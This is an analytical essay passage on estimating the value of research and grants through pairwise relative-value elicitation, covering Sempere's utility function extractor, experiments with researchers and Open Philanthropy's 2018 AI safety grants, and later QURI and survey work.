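He also doubted that a single unit could cover different causes. A fairly valuable paper on AI alignment might be worth 20 times a fairly valuable one on food security, depending partly on how much a reader cares about people who don't yet exist. He therefore rated each post within its own field, so 100 mQARPs of mental health research and 100 mQARPs of AI safety research need not be equally valuable. He thought it might be better to use a separate scale for each cause and let readers choose the conversion factors.

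Commenters persuaded Sempere that he had made at least three mistakes. Yagudin pointed out that the foundation had learned a lot from its hiring round and had moved to London partly as a result. Another reader had often seen people refer to the Cool Earth critique, so it had probably mattered more than Sempere thought. A third argued that the lottery report could have done harm by drawing money and staff to ALLFED from better uses. Sempere called an error rate of about 30 percent "quite brutal" and noted that it was a lower bound. The estimates had taken him 10 to 30 hours in total, and he thought one could cut this to an hour or less per estimate.

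He maintained that he could still compare projects. He was very unsure what the animal welfare analysis had achieved, and equally unsure about a post by a team that had considered starting a meat substitute company, but he would rather have had the analysis. This is reasonable, because the same unknown can affect both. A reader commenting on QURI's *Relative value functions* (2023) gave the example of two similar conferences. One can often judge fairly precisely how good one was compared with the other, but if one first converts each into some distant common unit, both get a wide interval and the precise comparison is lost.

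### The utility function extractor

Sempere presented his next tool, the utility function extractor, in November 2021 in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*. This web application shows the user two items at a time, and the user estimates directly how many times as valuable one is as the other. The application combines the answers into a utility function, which gives every item a number. If a user answers that Shannon's paper is worth 50 times as much as *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, they should be indifferent between that paper and 50 books as valuable as *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

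Sempere let users decide what "value" meant, and assumed that all the research was net positive. The tool therefore could not represent something like the hiring round, which he had valued below zero. *Utility Tools*, the documentation for his code, acknowledges that negative numbers also cause trouble when one combines answers.

The application chooses its questions by merge sort, a standard way of putting a list in order. It splits the list in half repeatedly until each piece contains one item. Then it merges the pieces back together in order, asking the user to compare two items whenever the merge depends on their order. With $n$ items, the number of questions grows roughly as $n \log n$. Fifteen items need at most 45 questions, while asking about every pair would take 105.

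Merge sort never lets a user claim that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But the ratios can still contradict each other, as in Sempere's own example:

- A is 2 times as valuable as B.
- A is 100 times as valuable as C.
- B is 10 times as valuable as C.

The first and third answers imply that A is worth 20 times as much as C, not 100. In 2021 Sempere concluded only that the ratio was between 20 and 100. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) calculates a single value instead. He gives one reference item a value of 1. For any other item, he finds every chain of comparisons that leads to the reference item and moves only up or only down the ranking. He multiplies the ratios along each of these monotonic paths and takes the geometric mean of the results. If C is the reference item, the two paths from A give 100 and 20, so A's value is their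 geometric mean, about 45. B has only the direct path, because going through A would mean moving up and then down, so B stays at 10.

Ryan Carey suggested in the comments that Sempere place all the items on a logarithmic scale and choose the positions that fit all the answers as closely as possible. If $r_{ij}$ is the user's ratio of item $i$ to item $j$, and $x_i$ is the logarithm of the value of item $i$, one minimises

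$$\sum_{(i,j)}\bigl(x_i-x_j-\log r_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

In the example, the direct answer for A and C is 5 times what the other two answers imply. Least squares spreads this discrepancy evenly, so each answer changes by a factor of the cube root of 5, or about 1.7.

| | A relative to C | B relative to C | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's answers | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Monotonic paths, C as reference | 45 | 10 | 4.5 |
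| Monotonic paths, A as reference | 45 | 22 | 2 |
| Least squares on logarithms | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |

Carey's method, least squares, is better because it gives the same ratios whichever item is set to 1. With Sempere's method, B is worth 10 or 22 times as much as C, depending on which item is the reference. Least squares is also easy to calculate because it is ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution, though Carey thought there might be no guarantee of finding the best one. In the comments on *Relative value functions*, the statistician Jonas Moss traced the method to a 1952 paper by Henry Scheffé and called the estimation "essentially a solved problem".

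### Six researchers and fifteen documents

In 2022 Sempere asked six researchers he respected to use the tool: Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Yagudin and Ozzie Gooen. Each spent one to two hours comparing 15 documents, which ranged from a forum comment on setting up a charity to Shannon's paper. The Goodhart paper was the reference item. Sempere expected the answers to be consistent enough that the group's average could serve as a unit of research value. Forecasters could then predict how valuable the group would find a new project, and a funder could pay for it accordingly.

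The six raters ranked the documents in fairly similar orders, with some exceptions. Zhang ranked one of his own forum posts much higher than the others did, though he gave another one of the lower ratings it received. Moorhouse rated a database of longtermist organisations more highly than the others did.

They agreed much less about the size of the differences. Moorhouse valued the most valuable document at about 130,000 times the least valuable, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude. Leech's values covered 12.6 orders of magnitude, a ratio of about 4 trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

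The researchers also contradicted themselves. Yagudin's answers included a chain of three ratios, 2, 100 and 2, which implied that one document was worth 400 times as much as another. When he compared that pair directly, he answered 33. Leech took particular care to be consistent, and mostly was, but in one case his direct answer was 10 while a chain of his other answers implied 50,000.

Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed the data by regression on the logarithms. The regression measures each person's inconsistency as the typical gap between their answers and the best-fitting scale. For five of the six people, this gap was between 0.86 and 1.04 in natural logarithms, so a typical answer was off by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Leech's was 2.22, a factor of about 9, but it fell to 0.87 when Moss removed four outliers from Leech's 36 answers. The method of combining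 answers also mattered, since Leech's highest and lowest documents are only about nine orders of magnitude apart in the regression.

Moss was impressed by how much the researchers agreed. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the six together scored 0.70. Leech and Yagudin scored 0.91 as a pair, and Leech and Moorhouse scored 0.40. These results are compatible with Sempere's less encouraging account. Anyone would rate Shannon's paper far above a forum comment, and including such extremes makes high agreement easy to get. Researchers who score 0.70 on such a list can still differ tenfold or more about a particular document.

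Combining all six raters' estimates still gave an imprecise answer. Moss's 95 percent interval for Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the Goodhart paper. He suspected that this interval was wrong, partly because the raters may have been answering different questions. Somebody else would eventually have invented information theory, and a rater who accounts for that should value Shannon's paper much less than one who doesn't. Sempere reported that some participants had been confused about what "value" meant. He planned to specify in future whether he meant counterfactual, Shapley or total value.

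### Can people answer such questions?

Zhang's main criticism was that he had very little intuition for what a piece of research had achieved unless he'd thought about it deeply. He thought most of the impact came from a few works and depended on whether very specific things had happened, such as a report changing one funder's decision or a post drawing certain people into the field. He added that this might just be an excuse for his own poor orderings. I find the criticism convincing, because a reader can judge a post's quality by reading it but can't tell whether a funder acted on it, and the tool didn't help participants find out.

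Another commenter, Hauke Hillebrandt, asked how such wide ranges fit with an argument that charities usually differ in cost-effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times. Leech replied that a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between *Superintelligence* and a stub of a wiki article was easy to justify, because the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue at least 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points. The two claims are compatible, since Hillebrandt's figure was about good done per dollar and the researchers were judging total value. A book that takes years to write can be worth far more than a wiki stub without being a far better use of each hour. But Moss's regression, which combines Leech's own answers, puts these two documents only about seven orders of magnitude apart.

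Leech thought the obvious improvement was for the researchers to discuss their largest disagreements and then rate the documents again. Many disagreements probably arose because only some of them knew a relevant fact, such as how many buyers of a book had read it. He acknowledged that this would work less well if some people were more persuasive or had higher status. Another commenter warned that reviewers who share their views may give too much weight to each other's criticisms. Leech suggested keeping the original ratings, so one could see how much they had changed. Sempere proposed something similar, but wanted each person to make their own answers more consistent before talking to the others.

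Moss advised against trying to be consistent. He saw each answer as a noisy measurement of an underlying opinion. If people work out their later answers from their earlier ones, the measurements are no longer independent, and an early mistake spreads. He would let people give contradictory answers, even circular ones, and use the regression to estimate the underlying opinion. The regression needs only enough questions to connect all the documents, directly or through other documents.

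His advice makes sense for finding out what people already think. But if they hold an opinion because they don't know some relevant fact, Leech's discussion might help, while measuring the opinion more precisely won't. Neither regression nor averaging can remove an error that all six researchers share. One can combine measurement with discussion by collecting independent answers first and letting people revise them afterwards.

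Sempere had hoped that aggregation would cancel out the noise, as it often does with forecasts. After seeing the results, he worried that it might be "garbage in, garbage out". He no longer trusted the group's average as a best guess at the truth, and wanted better ways of eliciting and combining judgements before building a forecasting system on them. But he kept the tool, changed it to accept ranges as well as single numbers, and used it again later that year on Open Philanthropy's grants.

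Some grant advisers still use a single unit. *My cost effectiveness unit* (2026), by an adviser to donors, rates AI safety donations in multiples of a 1 percent improvement in the value of the future per $5 billion. When two projects share an intermediate goal, the adviser recommends comparing them on that goal, so that uncertainty about the goal's value cancels out. The adviser does not publish the figures for converting intermediate goals into the common unit. A commenter argued that people should publish and compare such figures, citing the disagreements in Sempere's experiment.

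Sempere guessed that funders' preferences were about as inconsistent as those of his six researchers. He had not tested a separate group of funders, but he expected the six researchers to direct several million dollars in grants between them, by advising funds and influencing other longtermists.

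## Relative values tested on Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants

Sempere next tried the extractor on real grants. In September 2022 he published *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, in which six people estimated the relative value of nine grants. The grants were about four years old by then, so some information was available about their results.

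| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | AI safety research | $1,145,000 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | PhD support for seven machine learning researchers | $1,135,000 |
| Ought, a research organisation | General support | $525,000 |
| University of Oxford (GovAI) | Research on the global politics of AI | $429,770 |
| Wilson Center, a think tank | AI policy seminars | $400,000 |
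| Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | Scholarships | about $159,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Retraining people for AI safety work | $150,000 |
| AI Impacts, a research group | General support | $100,000 |
| Stanford University | Machine learning security research | $100,000 |

Sempere's published list has only eight entries because it leaves out the fellowships. The amount for those comes from Open Philanthropy and brings the total to $4.1 million. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* later listed $1,245,000 for the fellowships, but the table shows the figure Sempere used.

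Gooen, Leech, Sevilla and Yagudin had already taken part in the test with 15 documents. AI safety researcher Daniel Filan and an anonymous participant joined them. Sempere picked people whose judgement he trusted and who already knew something about these grants, since anyone else would have needed too long to read up on them.

Sempere asked for the counterfactual value of each grant relative to the others, judged ex post. He avoided asking what one should have expected in 2018 because that would have invited hindsight bias, and he avoided Shapley values because estimating them was "a headache". He asked about the grant rather than the project it funded because a grant may have achieved little, however good the work was, if the grantee could have found the money elsewhere. Anyone who wanted cost-effectiveness could divide a grant's value by its size in dollars.

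### Two methods, two answers

Each participant read a briefing by Sempere, then valued the grants in two ways. The first used the extractor, which now accepted ranges. An answer of "1 to 10" meant a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with 90 percent of its probability between 1 and 10.

The second method was a hierarchical tree. Participants compared the grants in each category with a reference grant, then compared the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. One participant guessed that such a year reduces existential risk by 0.03 percent, which would convert the tree's relative values into absolute ones. Someone found the tree painful to fill in.

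The participants then looked at both sets of results and gave a best guess. About a month later, they discussed the grants for an hour and made final estimates by dividing roughly 100 units of value among the grants. The whole process took each participant two to three hours. One of the six used only the extractor before the discussion, and another missed the discussion and read the notes instead.

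The two methods often gave incompatible answers. Five people each valued nine grants using both methods, producing 45 pairs of 90 percent intervals. In 19 pairs, the intervals did not overlap. This happened for six of one participant's nine grants and for one of another's. Sempere wrote that the estimates "did not tend to overlap", which is a slight overstatement, since 26 pairs did. But each pair came from the same person estimating the same quantity on roughly the same day, so the two intervals should have been nearly identical.

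One participant's answers to the extractor are public and show how such contradictions arise. They put the PhD fellowships at 100 to 1,000 times the value of the Ought grant, and GovAI at 20 to 50 times the value of the fellowships. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges puts GovAI at 2,000 times the value of the Ought grant, but when the participant compared the two directly, they answered 100 to 1,000 times.

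The same answers show a problem with the software. When ranges are this wide, the order of the two grants in a question can decide which one is rated higher. The participant wrote that they valued MIRI's potential new hire more than Ought's research, and estimated Ought's value at 0.1 to 5 times MIRI's. The median of that range is 0.71, which favours MIRI. But the application used the mean, which is 1.43 because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, so it recorded Ought as the better grant. If the participant had entered the same opinion the other way round, with MIRI's value at 0.2 to 10 times Ought's, the mean would have been 2.9 and the application would have recorded MIRI as the better grant.

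Negative values again caused problems in the extractor. Some participants thought a grant might have done harm, and the geometric mean can't combine positive and negative answers. Sempere wrote that this "wrought havoc" on the combined distributions. The processing, rather than the participants, may therefore have caused some of the 19 failures.

### Agreement after the discussion

After the discussion, the participants mostly agreed. Many attributed most of the value to a single grant, and they widely saw a tail of other grants as close to worthless. They still disagreed about the extent to which grants could have negative value.

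GovAI did particularly well. Before the discussion, one participant gave it 71 percent of the total value and the Cohen and Krasheninnikov scholarships 21.2 percent. GovAI was therefore worth 3.3 times as much by this estimate, but it also cost 2.7 times as much. That makes it only about 1.2 times as valuable per dollar, the ratio that would matter more to a funder choosing where to put the next $100,000. Cost matters less at the bottom of the list. The participant with the public answers thought the PhD fellowships were 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as the Berkeley grant, which cost almost the same.

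Each of the six participants gave a final estimate for GovAI as an interval, on a scale where all nine grants add up to about 100. The narrowest interval ran from 48 to 90 and the widest from 0.1 to 1,000. Another ran from −16 to 54, which allows for GovAI having done harm. Sempere pointed out that all six intervals overlap, which they do between 48 and 54. But overlap is a lenient test, because participants who are more uncertain give wider intervals, and the widest one here would overlap with almost any estimate.

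Sempere considered the convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy. He cited Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that rational people with the same prior beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing. If the participants had pooled what they knew, one should expect them to agree. He recognised that social pressure and groupthink would also produce agreement, but noted that deferring to whoever knew most about a grant could improve the estimates.

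The agreement seems to be even weaker evidence than that, because all six had received the same briefing, which included Sempere's own opinions. Some of them complained about this. Sempere wasn't very worried, because he thought anchoring on an accurate summary did no harm, just as forecasters may anchor on a base rate. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who commented on the draft, replied that he would want forecasters to find their own base rate, and that of course Sempere thought the anchor was accurate, since the opinions were his. Lifland is right, because a group that starts from one person's summary and then talks for an hour will tend to agree whether or not the summary is correct. Sempere said that next time he would keep the briefing closer to plain facts, and that having a separate group value the grants independently would be a better check.

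It is also hard to tell how much the discussion changed the participants' estimates. They accidentally gave means before it and medians after it. These can be far apart for a skewed distribution (a range of 0.01 to 10 has a mean of 2.9 and a median of 0.3), so the switch may explain some of the apparent change. A reader found further errors in the final table. The combined interval for the fellowships went down to −73, although no individual had gone below −2.4, and one participant's interval of 250 to 320 did not contain their own median of 35.

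Another commenter thought Sempere should have asked for single numbers. A participant who saw an 80 percent chance that a line of research was useless could reasonably have multiplied the whole estimate by 0.2 or drawn a wide distribution with most of its weight near zero. Sempere replied that both were possible, depending on whether one wants the expected value or the spread of outcomes, and that distributions reveal disagreements and let people calculate the value of further information. But he couldn't remember telling participants which of the two he wanted, and he thought this might explain why many of their intervals spanned only a factor of ten.

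The participants were lukewarm about the results. One was left sceptical of pairwise comparisons and very surprised by what their own answers implied. This participant attributed the later agreement to common sense, because people had reached it by moving points between grants rather than comparing pairs. Another called the results "clearly mediocre" but a good base for better work, and thought data was the main thing missing. If a grant funds ten people, an evaluator would ideally have a table of everything they produced, with comments from others in the field.

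### What it would cost to evaluate every grant

Sempere estimated that the experiment had taken 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, including his time organising it and writing it up. He guessed that effective altruist funders made 300 to 1,000 grants a year. At that rate, the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time staff could evaluate all of them, which was fewer than he had expected.

The estimate leaves out most of the research, because Sempere had chosen well-known grants and people who already knew them, and each participant spent only 10 to 30 minutes reading. A typical small grant to an individual is much less well known, as he had found with the LTFF. Lifland said he would be more excited about evaluating whole organisations or research agendas in depth than about extending shallow estimates to every grant.

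### A pathway to impact for GovAI

Sempere also tried the main alternative, a pathway-to-impact estimate, which splits a project's effect into steps, gives each a probability or size, and multiplies them. His example was GovAI, which studies how to govern advanced AI. He supposed GovAI would matter if DeepMind, a London AI company, built artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most of what people can) before 2030. He first gave each step a single number, then a range.

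| Step | Single number | 90 percent range | Mean of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives before 2030 | 12% | 1–30% | 9.3% |
| If so, someone builds it in Britain | 30% | 10–50% | 25% |
| If so, DeepMind builds it | 90% | 80–100% | 90% |
| GovAI raises the chance that it goes well | 5 points | 0.1–10 points | 2.7 points |
| Product | 0.16 points | | 0.06 points |

The means and products in the table are recalculated from his inputs and don't match his results. Using the single numbers, he got a reduction in existential risk of 0.081 percentage points, exactly half the correct figure. He had assumed that GovAI would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 percent, and he seems to have multiplied by the 50 percent as well as by the 5 points.

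He calculated 0.52 points from the ranges, which is about nine times too high and above roughly 98 percent of the outcomes the ranges imply. He remarked that it should surprise nobody that the ranges gave a result about ten times higher than the single numbers did. The correct result from the ranges is about a third of the result from the single numbers, mainly because he had become less optimistic about the last step while writing the ranges.

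A few lines later the reduction became 0.72 points, with no explanation. Sempere combined this with Linch Zhang's estimate that longtermists should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.01 points, which made GovAI's work worth $7.2 billion to $72 billion. A reduction of 0.06 points would make it worth about $600 million to $6 billion, still more than a thousand times the 2018 grant.

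His conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity survives the corrections, but only because almost any grant would pass at these prices. With his first three single numbers and the lower of Zhang's two prices, the $429,770 grant is worth its cost if GovAI improves the chance of a good outcome at DeepMind by about a thousandth of a percentage point, an effect no one could distinguish from zero. The calculation also covers GovAI as a whole, while the participants had been valuing one grant, and it doesn't estimate how much of GovAI's work depended on that money.

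The result depends almost entirely on the 5 points. Sempere gave them mainly because Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind, which matched GovAI's stated aim of having people in a position to carry out safety strategies. He admitted that this was very crude and that a better estimate might range from under 0.5 points to more than 5.

Lifland objected that the estimate was too optimistic and that it left out field-building in AI governance, which he expected to be GovAI's most important contribution. Leaving out a benefit should make an estimate too low, so Lifland must have thought that Sempere had greatly overrated the route through DeepMind. Sempere pointed again to Dafoe's job and maintained that a handwavy estimate was still meaningful, which doesn't address the objection about field-building. Field-building could be added as a second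 pathway with its own steps, though the numbers would be even harder to guess.

Sempere's best argument for pathway estimates was that other people can check them. For example, anyone with a calculator can find the errors in his own estimates, and Lifland could name the missing step. A participant who answers that GovAI is worth 20 to 50 times as much as the fellowships gives no calculation to check.

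### What became of relative values

After the experiment, Sempere preferred relative values for fairly small decisions. For important ones, he preferred pathway estimates, which take more work. He had previously thought that directly estimating something like existential risk would take too much work, but was now more convinced that people could do it. He also suggested that ratios might still be a good format for storing numbers, even if quick pairwise questions were a poor way to get those numbers from people.

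QURI developed the second idea in 2023 as relative value functions. A relative value function is code that takes any two items and returns the distribution of their ratio. For example, someone very unsure how much good a dollar does might value $1 at 0.001 to 100 minutes of healthy life, and $5 at 0.005 to 500 minutes. A reader who sees only these two ranges and treats them as independent will conclude that there is more than a one in three chance that $1 is worth more than $5. A relative value function uses the same uncertain quantity for both, so the uncertainty cancels, and $5 comes out at just under five times the value of $1.

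One commenter pointed out that any single row of such a table of ratios determines the rest if the table is consistent, so the table seems to contain nothing that an ordinary list in one unit doesn't. The reply was that this holds only if the list also records how the uncertainties are correlated, which such lists almost never do. That answers the objection, but it also shows that the proposal is modest. The functions keep information that a list would lose and prevent the contradictions that the extractor allowed, but they can't provide a good estimate of what a grant achieved. The simplest version also still fails when a value may be zero or negative, which was already a problem in 2022.

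Sempere used relative values again to divide prize money, as he reported in *Winners of the Squiggle Experimentation and 80,000 Hours Quantification Challenges* (2023). Squiggle is QURI's programming language for estimates, and 80,000 Hours is a charity that gives career advice. In the second contest, three judges estimated the relative value of five attempts to quantify the impact of recommended careers, and each entrant got the corresponding share of $5,000, from $528 to $1,253. The method suits this task because dividing a prize requires no outside unit of value. The judges thought the entries were far from complete, and Sempere concluded that QURI had probably underestimated the difficulty of estimating the impact of career pathways.

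The first contest shows how far a judgement of something's value can be from its value in hindsight. The judges gave only 7 percent of the value to a forecast of the number of effective altruist billionaires in five years. The forecast included a 5 to 10 percent chance that the number would fall. Shortly after the judging, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the movement lost a billionaire and a major funder. Sempere thought people might have made better decisions if they had used the forecast, but it seemed to him that everyone had forgotten it.

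The blogger Scott Alexander ran a larger exercise with relative values, reported in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (Alexander, 2024). He asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods in units of one additional technical alignment researcher from a training programme, and kept 50 of 61 responses. The median respondent thought that one such researcher was equal in value to $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker. Improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points was worth about 65 researchers, or $8.1 million.

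One commenter found the policy figure extremely implausible, given the power of the US government over the leading AI companies. Alexander mostly agreed, but suggested that influential think tanks were asking for $2 to $5 million, so $8 million might buy such an improvement. Others replied that "5 percentage points" was too poorly defined to argue about. As in Sempere's experiments, the survey's respondents may have been valuing different things. The survey also compared everything with one unit, so its answers couldn't be checked for contradictions like those the extractor had exposed. Another commenter found that people who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds highly too, and that the same was true of outreach and technical research, which suggests that the answers reflected real opinions, though not necessarily correct ones.

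Some grantmakers still work without such numbers. In a later comment, Alexander said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds AI safety work, hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him. They investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars using "common-sense models", for example that an organisation seems good and underfunded.
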